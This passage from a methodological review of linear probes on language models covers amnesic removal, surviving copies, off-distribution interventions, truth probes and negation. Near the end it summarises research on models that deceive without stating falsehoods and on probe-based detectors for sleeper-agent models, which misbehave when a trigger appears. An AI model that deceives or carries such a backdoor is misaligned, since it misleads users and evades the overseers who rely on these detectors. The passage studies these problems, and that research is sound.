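The probes for the start and end of phrases beat guessing by about 25 points, yet removing the information they found did not reduce the model's performance. The named-entity probe beat guessing by only 7 points, but removing named-entity information lowered performance by 9 points more than removing random directions did. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much the model depends on the property.

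Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy has almost no rank correlation with the effect of removal (about 0.09 in size). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the correlation covers only six properties and does not account for how many dimensions were removed for each. Removing dependency labels had the largest effect, but it took out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many random directions did nearly as much damage. Subtracting the random losses moves dependency labels from first place to fourth and raises the correlation to about 0.6, although six properties are too few to establish that correlation either.

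There is better evidence that BERT uses parts of speech, because removing this information led it to predict words of the wrong part of speech. In another experiment, the researchers hid each word from BERT, as in its original training, and removed the information that distinguishes 12 part-of-speech tags. BERT's accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82 to 17 per cent, while random removal did not reduce it. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43 to 34 per cent. In place of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or a verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after it.

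Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had removed more than the intended property. They gave the correct labels back to the model as extra input and trained its final step to use them. This restored word prediction for most properties, but only to 74 per cent for dependency labels, so removing the dependency information must have destroyed other information too.

A model may use a property at some layers but not others. The researchers suggest that BERT processes phrase boundaries earlier and no longer needs them at the end. When they removed phrase boundaries from the middle layers, with the words hidden, BERT predicted words less accurately, though removing the starts of phrases had only a small effect. Removing parts of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could extract the tags accurately only from the last few layers. The layer with the best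 probe score therefore did not reliably show where BERT relied on the property.

### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that probes can pick up features the model uses. Belinkov contrasts this with Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that they don't always do so. Both can be true, and neither result is surprising given the differences in the studies' designs.

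Giulianelli and colleagues chose a property that their test required, the subject's number. Nobody can reliably pick between "writes" and "write" without knowing it. Elazar and colleagues tested six properties against word prediction in general, and not all six had to matter at the final layer.

Any finding that a model does not use a property also depends on the test. Changing number had little effect on the LSTM's predictions overall, because only a few words in a text depend on it. If Giulianelli and colleagues had looked only at general word prediction, they might have concluded that the LSTM did not use number.

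### Copies that survive removal

Many researchers remove only the one direction their probe found. Jiang shows that this usually leaves the property in place. Suppose a layer stores the same yes-or-no property *y* twice, as *h* = (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, *y*). The old probe now fails, but a new probe can read the second copy perfectly. The model's performance collapses if it reads the first copy and doesn't change if it reads the second, even though the layer still stores the property in both cases.

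To test for this, Jiang removed a probe's direction from small networks and trained a new probe on what remained. The networks tracked bracket depth, parity (whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even), or the combined effect of a series of permutations. In 58 of 60 trained networks, the new probe scored within 0.02 of the original probe.

Jiang then used the same iterative procedure as Elazar and colleagues, removing up to 100 of the networks' 128 dimensions. The losses below are percentages of the network's advantage over guessing, averaged over four networks of each type.

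| Task and network | Directions removed | Loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | about 96 | 94.5 | 0.1 |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | about 66 | 97.2 | 0.0 |
| Bracket depth, transformer | 32 | 82.9 | 3.8 |
| Bracket depth, transformer | 100 | 93.2 | 58.6 |

Mamba-2 is a design that carries a running state forward, as an LSTM does. Removing a single direction had reduced performance on parity and permutations by at most 5 per cent, so someone could easily have concluded that the networks did not use what the probe had found. On bracket depth, the comparison with random directions is more informative with 32 directions than with 100, because removing 100 random directions destroys most of the network's ability.

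Jiang concludes that the loss after removing one direction, whether large or near zero, does not show whether the model needs the property. That is right about need, but a large loss is still evidence that the model uses the property. If performance collapses when the first copy is removed, and removing random directions of similar variance does no damage, the model was using that copy. Jiang made this comparison and found that removing the matched random directions caused almost no loss. A loss near zero is much weaker evidence that the model does not use the property, because the model may be using another copy.

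The iterative procedure is also limited because it removes only what linear probes can find. In one Mamba network trained on parity, a new probe did no better than chance after 23 directions were removed, yet the network still solved the task. The answer may have survived in a form that linear probes can't detect. In the larger pretrained models, probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases within Jiang's limit of 256 directions, so most of those removals were incomplete.

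Jiang also found that the layer where the probe was most accurate was not the one where removing the probe's direction harmed the model most. In Mamba-130M, a pretrained model further trained to track bracket depth, the probe did best at layer 23, with 99.0 per cent accuracy. Removing its direction there lowered the model's performance by 0.7 per cent, while doing the same at layer 19 lowered it by 46 per cent.

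### Activations that the model never produces

An intervention can remove too little, or it can push the activations outside their normal range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) tested three common intervention methods in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* and found that all three produced activations unlike the model's natural ones. They also proved that just swapping coordinates between natural activations will eventually produce unnatural ones, unless the natural activations fill a box aligned with the axes.

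Suppose a model's natural activations all lie within a circle of radius 1, and both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural. An experimenter who takes the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gets (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle.

Suppose that a later unit switches on only when the two numbers add up to more than 1.5. Within the circle, their sum never exceeds about 1.41, so the unit stays off on every real input. At (1, 1) the sum is 2, and the unit switches on. If the unit then produces the output the experimenter expected, the intervention will seem to confirm the hypothesis through a mechanism that the model never uses. Grant and colleagues call such cases pernicious. They call a divergence harmless if later computation ignores it, though whether it is harmless also depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

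The two are hard to distinguish in practice because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, nobody knows in advance which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason. Random directions are only a partial safeguard, since they may not activate the same dormant units. Smaller changes should help. Giulianelli and colleagues made a slight adjustment and checked that general word prediction stayed much the same, which makes it less likely that their intervention succeeded for the wrong reason. Removing 738 of 768 dimensions does not give the same reassurance. Grant and colleagues propose a penalty that keeps the changed activations closer to natural ones, which they describe as a first step.

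### Tracing what feeds the probe

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, compare the parts of a model that contribute to a probe's score with the parts that contribute to the model's next token. They replace some of the model's layers with an approximation built from many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then trace which features raise the probe's score and which raise the next token's score, and switch off the features that appear in only one of the two sets.

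For a toxicity probe on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, the results were as follows:

| Features switched off | Change in probe score (from 102.5) | Prompts where the next token changed |
|---|---|---|
| Those that feed only the probe | −61.2 | 0% |
| Those that feed only the next token | −0.7 | 100% |
| Those that feed both | −66.0 | 38% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that the machinery that represents the concept is separate from the machinery that produces the output. They give the example of a report that quotes an abusive message and continues neutrally. The model may represent the abuse even though the next word doesn't need to express it.

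The separation is partly built into the method. The features classed as feeding only the probe are those that the tracing did not link to the next token, so switching them off was unlikely to change it. Switching off the shared features lowered the probe's score slightly more than switching off the probe's own features did, which suggests considerable overlap. For a truthfulness probe, switching off the probe's own features lowered the score by 12 points and changed the next token in a quarter of prompts. Switching off the shared features lowered the score by 39 points.

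The test also counts only changes to the most likely next token. A feature could alter the probabilities without changing which token is most likely, or affect something the model writes several sentences later. Much of what the probe detected had no effect by this measure, but it could still affect the response as a whole.

### What the probe can read and what the model can report

Researchers can also look for a gap between encoding and use by asking the model the question the probe was trained to answer. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, did this in November 2026 with OLMo 3 32B, a language model whose developers have published versions from many stages of its training.

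The model read nine short numbered sentences. While it read one of them, the researchers added a vector to its activations at every word of that sentence, without changing the text. They then asked the model which sentence they had altered. A linear probe answered the same question from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. These are the percentages of correct answers, where guessing scores 11.1 and the added vector is four times as long as a typical activation vector:

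| Version of the model | Layer of the change | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens of training | 0 | 98.3 | 11.1 |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1 | 89.6 |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1 | 37.7 |

Early in training, the probe located the change almost every time, while the model did no better than chance. By the end, the model's accuracy had risen by 78 points and the probe's by less than one, so the probe's accuracy reflected almost none of the model's improvement.

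The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because each trained on 288 labelled examples, while the model received none and had to interpret the question. A model so early in its training may not have learned how to answer. It would have scored exactly 11.1 per cent by always naming the same sentence, because the researchers altered each of the nine equally often. The gap at layer 6 is more informative, since the same released model answered well when the change was at layer 0.

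The probe beat chance even before the model was trained, locating the change 37.2 per cent of the time. In three other randomly initialized networks, with no question in the prompt and a vector twice as strong, probes got 31.5 per cent right just after the list and 21.5 per cent after another 256 tokens. The network's design is enough to carry a trace of the change forward without training.

Rubin and colleagues caution against treating a correct answer as evidence that the model can generally inspect its internal computation, because it may only need to detect a trace that is easy to read. They also did not show that the released model uses the same trace as the probe when it answers correctly. To test that, someone would have to remove the trace the probe reads and ask the model again.

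## Why an easy method is easily misread, and what careful practice requires

Training a probe is much easier than designing the careful interventions needed to find out whether a model uses a property. Hewitt and colleagues describe probing as "mechanically simple, but philosophically hard to interpret", and the simplicity makes the difficulty of interpretation easy to overlook.

### How an easy result becomes a large claim

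Anyone with some labelled sentences and access to a model's activations can train a linear probe with a few lines of standard code. The program will report an accuracy, say 71 per cent, even if the labels are poorly chosen or the model has nothing to do with the property. Finding out what produced that accuracy takes more work than measuring it, because a control task, a plain-input baseline, an untrained copy of the model and a second dataset each require at least one more experiment. A study can therefore look finished when most of the work remains.

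The researcher also names the property before the experiment begins. Suppose a file of statements has a column headed "true", and someone changes the heading to "commonly believed". If people commonly believe all the true statements in the file and none of the false ones, both headings are accurate, and the probe will learn the same weights under either. The experiment gives no reason to prefer either name, but a researcher who used the first heading will probably call the result a "truth direction". Belinkov adds that researchers can only probe for properties they have thought of in advance, and mostly for those that someone has already annotated.

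Probing for the wrong property can also hide information that a network holds. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) reviews published probes on Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, where a move can flip the opponent's discs to the player's own colour. A linear probe that labelled each square as black, white or empty was right 74 per cent of the time. Garg got 80 per cent by using only who had placed each disc and ignoring all the flips. But when researchers labelled the same squares as "mine", "theirs" or empty, from the point of view of the player to move, a linear probe reached 99 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the method that ignores flips. Someone who had tried only the colours might have concluded that the network kept no usable record of the board.

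A model with 32 layers also gives a researcher at least 32 chances of a good score. Suppose no layer contains relevant information and the test set has 100 statements, half of them true. Each probe's accuracy then varies around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best of 32 independent probes will score about 60 per cent on average. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real average would be lower. The remedy is to choose the layer on separate data, as *LUMOS* (2026) does for a probe that predicts whether statements are true. Readers still need the other layers' scores to tell whether the chosen layer is special.

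Finally, the words used to describe a good probe score have several meanings. Barez and colleagues accept "*P* is encoded" as a conclusion from a successful probe, but not "the model uses *P*". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, are stricter. If activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, they allow "refusal is decodable from this layer" but not "the model represents refusal here". Many readers would take "encodes" and "represents" to mean the same thing. Writers can then easily move from "a probe can predict it" to "the layer encodes it", "the model represents it" and "the model knows it" without running another experiment.

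### A probe for true and false statements

Probes for truth show all of this at work. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba". They ran the statements through a language model and saved the activations at the last word. They then trained an MLP probe with three hidden layers on five of the topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning about one topic. They tried five layers of each model. These are the accuracies for the best layer, in per cent, with a similar probe on BERT for comparison:

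| Base model | Cities | Inventions | Elements | Animals | Companies | Facts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, layer 16 | 92.2 | 89.4 | 69.4 | 77.7 | 86.6 | 82.5 | 83.0 |
| OPT-6.7B, layer 20 | 81.3 | 72.7 | 62.0 | 60.6 | 81.2 | 68.2 | 71.0 |
| BERT | 53.6 | 55.4 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 55.3 | 53.0 | 54.3 |

The BERT probe scored barely better than guessing. If the wording of the statements had revealed the answers, the probe would probably have scored higher. So the larger models' activations contain something relevant that is not obvious from the text.

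Azaria and Mitchell go further and write that testing on a new topic requires the probe to extract the model's "internal belief". When they shuffled the labels, the probe fitted only 62.5 per cent of its training examples, compared with 86.4 per cent with the real labels. They rightly conclude that the probe is too small to memorize everything and must be exploiting some pattern. But they also take the result as a sign that the truth of a statement is inherent to the model. This doesn't follow, because a probe would find any property that regularly accompanies truth easier to fit than shuffled labels.

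Their other experiment suggests that such a companion might be plausibility. They had OPT write 245 sentences, which three people checked. The probe on layer 20 classified only 60 per cent of them correctly, and layer 28 was now the best, at 64 per cent. Azaria and Mitchell found the change of layer perplexing. The probes called about 70 per cent of the sentences true, although fewer than half were, and Azaria and Mitchell suggest that the probes may classify any plausible sentence as true.

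The title also claims more than the experiments show. In the main experiment, the model read statements from tables and from ChatGPT, and reading a false statement is not lying. The false sentences that OPT wrote may have been mistakes rather than lies.

Later work has added to the claim. Azaria and Mitchell called their method SAPLMA, for "Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations". *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) expands the same letters as "Self-Awareness Probe for Large Model Activations" and describes the method's central idea as a form of self-awareness in language models, although the probe is still a small classifier trained on true/false labels.

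### What happens with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They first trained only on statements about other topics. They then added the original, unnegated versions of the test statements, together with several hundred negated statements from another topic. For each dataset and layer they kept the best of ten probes, which should flatter the results. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

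| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, extra training | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 59.6 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| 60 (last) | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |

Before the extra training, five of the six scores on negated statements were worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored even lower, under 20 per cent, because it would have been right about a negated fact only when it was wrong about the original. So the negation did affect the probes' answers, but not nearly enough.

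Levinstein and Herrmann list features that the probes may have learned instead of truth, including "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks". Any of these would have scored just as well on the original data. Better data can rule out some of them, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that it can rule out all of them. Researchers need statements they can label with confidence, and these are mostly well known, easy to check and uncontroversial.

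Training without labels doesn't solve this problem. Levinstein and Herrmann also tested Contrast-Consistent Search, which trains a probe on pairs of statements, one the negation of the other, to assign probabilities that are close to 0 or 1 and add up to 1. Their probes met these conditions well but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time. On the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for statements without a negation and 0.035 for those with one, so the probe had mostly learned to detect negation. Even a method that avoided this could produce a probe that tracks "true and commonly believed" rather than truth, because the probabilities that a statement has and lacks this property also add up to 1.

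### The case for a truth direction

The failure on negated statements counts against those probes, but the model could still represent truth in a form they missed. *Truth is Universal* (2024) points out that Azaria and Mitchell trained only on affirmative statements, and argues that language models do have a linear representation of truth. It describes two directions, one that tracks truth in every statement and another whose relation to truth reverses when the statement contains "not".

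A small example shows how this could mislead a probe. Suppose that two activations respond to statements as follows:

| Statement | First activation | Second activation | Score with weights (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| true, affirmative | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| false, affirmative | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| true, negated | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| false, negated | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The first activation always tracks truth. On affirmative statements the second one does too, and its signal is stronger, so a probe trained only on those statements will rely on it more. With the weights (1, 2), the probe gets every affirmative statement right and every negated one wrong, whereas with the weights (1, 0) it would get all four right.

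Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found almost exactly this in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained linear probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. But on statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. A feature that represented only whether the city is in the named country would produce both results.

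In the middle layers the problem disappeared, and probes trained on affirmative statements worked on negated ones. At layer 7, the direction that reverses with "not" explained about 38 per cent of the variance related to truth, and the general direction about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which *Truth is Universal* had analysed, each explained about 33 per cent, and in later layers the general direction dominated. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the pair of directions as a stage in the model's processing. Accuracy on simple statements was already nearly perfect at layer 4, so it would not have revealed these changes.

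There is also good evidence that simple wording doesn't explain how far truth probes transfer. Garg trained text classifiers on short sequences of characters and words from statements earlier researchers had used. On two sets about which of two numbers is larger, these classifiers were right 97 to 99 per cent of the time, so a probe's success within those sets is weak evidence about the model. But a text classifier trained on the number comparisons scored only 49 per cent on statements about Spanish translations, while the published probes scored 97. A text classifier trained on statements about cities scored 50 per cent on negated statements about translations, while the probes scored 96 to 99.

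A list of word sequences contains no information about what a Spanish word means, so the probes must have relied on something the language model had learned. It could still be something simpler than truth, such as whether the parts of a statement usually go together. The probes' success on negated statements makes that less likely.

### How general the direction is

Poulis and colleagues found clear limits to how well probes generalize to harder statements. They made statements harder by adding steps, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on these five-city statements had an AUROC of 0.82, so a linear probe could extract some information about whether they were true. A probe trained on two-city versions had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city statements. Similarly, probes trained on equations with one operation did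 much worse on equations with two or three.

The prompt mattered as well. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement, the probes for simple facts learned directions almost at right angles to those they had learned without it. Arithmetic probes, on the other hand, transferred better to simple facts when the prompt asked for an assessment. It is therefore risky to speak of "the truth direction" of a model without naming the layer, the prompt and the kind of statement. (The four models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and the harder statements were also longer, which may account for some of the difference.)

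*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four, but they missed sycophantic lying and what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types of truth, well below the 0.5 of guessing. A single probe trained on all the types together did well on each of them, and the researchers conclude that some directions work across all these domains.

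A linear probe trained on two domains can work in both even if the model has no single feature for truth. Suppose a model has one feature that tracks truth in statements of fact and another that tracks honesty in replies to users. A probe trained on both kinds of data can add the two features together. A probe that transfers to a domain absent from its training data is better evidence that the model represents something the domains share.

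Poor transfer doesn't prove that a model's activations lack information about truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues that a truth probe can fail even when a linear probe could recover the truth from the same activations. If all the training examples come from contexts in which the model complies with its instructions, the labels for truth can exactly match those for the prescribed answer, or be their exact opposite. Training then can't distinguish the two, and the probe may track the prescribed answer instead of the truth in contexts where that relationship no longer holds.

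### From truth to belief and deception

Even a probe that tracked truth perfectly would not measure what the model believes. If a model is mistaken about 20 per cent of a set of statements, a perfect probe for its beliefs would agree with the correct labels only 80 per cent of the time. A probe that scored 94 per cent would have to be picking up something else. Researchers who want to study beliefs therefore need statements on which the model is wrong, and they can learn little from accuracy on well-known facts.

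Levinstein and Herrmann give a related example of an uncle whose advice on shares is always wrong. Someone who does the opposite of what he recommends can make excellent forecasts. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not his opinions, and he doesn't act on them. In the same way, a probe learns whatever translation of the activations makes its answers accurate. On the sentences that OPT wrote, for example, Azaria and Mitchell's probes worked best when the researchers counted a sentence as true only if the probe's output was above about 0.88, so an output of 0.7 evidently didn't mean that the model was 70 per cent sure.

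Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions from the philosopher Harding for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. Probe accuracy is evidence only for the first condition. Barez and colleagues report that Marks and Tegmark tested truth directions by intervening on them, which provides some evidence on the second. Levinstein and Herrmann think that beliefs might well help a model predict text, and that whether language models have them is an empirical question.

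Deception is even further from what a truth probe measures. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, objects that using truth probes to catch deception assumes that deceiving is the same as lying. In his experiments with three open models, some could reliably deceive without stating anything false. If someone asks who ate the cake and the culprit replies "I was in the garden all afternoon", the reply may be true. An ideal truth probe would then classify it as true, which would mislead anyone who had called the probe a deception detector.

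### A detector and a measurement

People train probes either to build a detector, such as a filter that flags false statements, or to measure something about the model, and these two purposes are easy to confuse. It doesn't matter how much a detector learns from its labels, because its users only care whether it works on new data. But when a probe is used for measurement, that learning makes the result hard to interpret.

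Azaria and Mitchell faced this choice with the sentences that OPT wrote. They expected that training the probe on some of those sentences and testing it on the rest would raise accuracy a lot, because the probe would learn which types of sentence OPT tends to get right. They agreed that this might be useful in practice, but decided against it because they wanted to know about the model's internal state. They did use 30 per cent of the sentences to choose a better threshold, which raised the best accuracy on the others to 71 per cent, an improvement if the probe is used as a filter.

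A detector can work very well even if the explanation behind its name is wrong. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", language models trained to behave badly only when a trigger appears, such as the year 2024 in the prompt. The detector's direction came from pairs of short dialogues in which the model answers yes or no to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" It separated triggered from ordinary prompts with an AUROC above 0.99, though it was built without examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues thought that the activations for the two kinds of prompt were so far apart that many directions would separate them. The detector is still just as useful on these models, but its success gives little reason to think that the model has an idea of its own dangerousness and that the probe reads it.

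A detector must meet a different standard that is no easier to meet. A threshold that works on one dataset may fail on another, as it did for Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests. Even an accurate detector can give mostly false alarms when the thing it detects is rare. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 94 per cent of true statements and 94 per cent of false ones, and 100 statements in 10,000 are false. It will flag 94 false statements and 594 true ones, so only 14 per cent of its warnings will be correct.

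Whether a probe is used to detect an attribute or to study the model, its accuracy should be compared with that of a classifier that reads only the text. Garg examined published probes that predicted a user's age, gender, education and social status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy. A text classifier reached 92 to 98 per cent on the same conversations, so someone who needs a detector could use the text instead. The probes' accuracy also reveals very little about whether the model represents its user's attributes, because the users in these conversations were role-played characters written to reveal them.

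### What Belinkov recommends

Belinkov's review ends with advice that depends on what the researcher wants to find out:

| Aim | Advice |
|---|---|
| Any probing experiment | Define the base model's task and data, and the probe's task, data and design. Set a lower and an upper bound. Use a control task for properties of words or a control dataset for properties of sentences. |
| To learn how easily a probe can extract the property | Measure the probe's complexity as well as its accuracy. |
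| To design a new kind of probe | Report the trade-off between accuracy and complexity. |
| To learn whether the model uses the property | Intervene on the activations. |
| To limit what the probe can learn by itself | Use a probe without trained parameters where possible. |

He doesn't expect every study to do all of this. He thinks absolute claims about a representation's quality are hard to support, but that good controls can support relative ones, for example that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another. Researchers have set the upper bound using human performance, the best published result, or a separate model trained on the task without being limited to frozen activations.

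Garg turns the two bounds into a scale:

share recovered = (probe's score − lower bound) / (upper bound − lower bound)

If the text alone gives a lower bound of 50 per cent and the upper bound is 100, a probe that scores 94 recovers 88 per cent of the gap between them. If the lower bound is 90, the same probe recovers only 40 per cent. Because the result depends so much on the lower bound, Garg recommends choosing it before looking at the probe's score. Barez and colleagues add that researchers should show the trend across layers as well as the peak, and repeat the experiment with other random seeds and other splits of the data.

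Nobody seems to have counted how many probing studies follow such advice. The nearest evidence is about interpretability research in general, and it doesn't show how often researchers leave out controls. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked ten papers, two of them on probing, and found no section setting out the assumptions behind the causal claims, though six papers discussed some assumptions. They also report no such sections in a larger set of 30, but there the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal one. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and don't present the figures as estimates for the field. In a study by Joshi and colleagues, AI raters judged that between 34 and 63 per cent of 186 interpretability claims went beyond their evidence.

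### An audit of one claim

Suppose researchers report that "layer 20 knows whether a statement is true", with 94 per cent accuracy. They trained a linear probe on 4,000 short statements about cities and animals and tested it on 1,000 others. Before any checks, their evidence supports only the claim that a linear probe on layer 20 correctly labelled 94 per cent of 1,000 held-out statements about cities and animals.

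Each row of the table takes one check and gives a hypothetical result that would weaken the claim, along with the strongest statement the researchers could still defend if they got that result. Each row assumes that the checks above it found no problem.

| Check | Result that would weaken the claim | Strongest sentence still justified |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the layer on separate data, then test once on new statements | Accuracy falls to 88 per cent | "A linear probe on layer 20 labels about 88 per cent of such statements correctly." |
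| Same probe on plain word vectors | 92 per cent | "A probe can predict the labels from layer 20, but almost as well from the words alone." |
| Same probe on an untrained copy of the model | 91 per cent | "A probe can predict the labels from layer 20, but most of this needs no training of the model." |
| Control task: a random label for each pairing, such as Paris with France, kept wherever the pairing recurs | 93 per cent, so selectivity is close to zero | "A probe can predict the labels from layer 20, but it may have learned the individual facts from its training labels." |
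| Negated statements | 40 per cent | "For affirmative statements about cities and animals, layer 20 contains a linearly readable feature that accompanies truth." |
| Popular misconceptions and little-known truths | The probe labels most of the misconceptions true | "Layer 20 contains a linearly readable feature that may track what people commonly say." |
| Same probe on every other layer | 93 to 95 per cent from layer 12 onwards | "A linear probe can tell true statements from false ones at any layer from 12 onwards." |
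| Change the probe's direction, and random directions for comparison | The model's answers change no more than with random directions | "Truth is linearly readable at layer 20, but we have no evidence that the model uses this direction." |
| Statements that the model itself gets wrong | The probe sides with the correct labels against the model's answers | "Layer 20 contains information about truth that the model's answers do not reflect." |

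The result in the last row would be interesting in its own right. It might mean that the model has the right answer but doesn't give it, or that the probe, like the uncle's relative, has learned to turn the activations into better answers than the model can. The researchers would have to find out which before claiming anything about what the model knows.

If every check supported the paper's claim, the researchers could report that a linearly readable feature at layer 20 of this model tracks truth across the kinds of statement they tested, follows the model's own mistakes, and affects its answers. That would be a substantial discovery, and it would satisfy all three of Harding's conditions for those statements. It would be better to call the feature a representation of truth in the model than to say that layer 20 "knows" anything, since the layer only passes on its activations and the rest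 of the network produces the answers.
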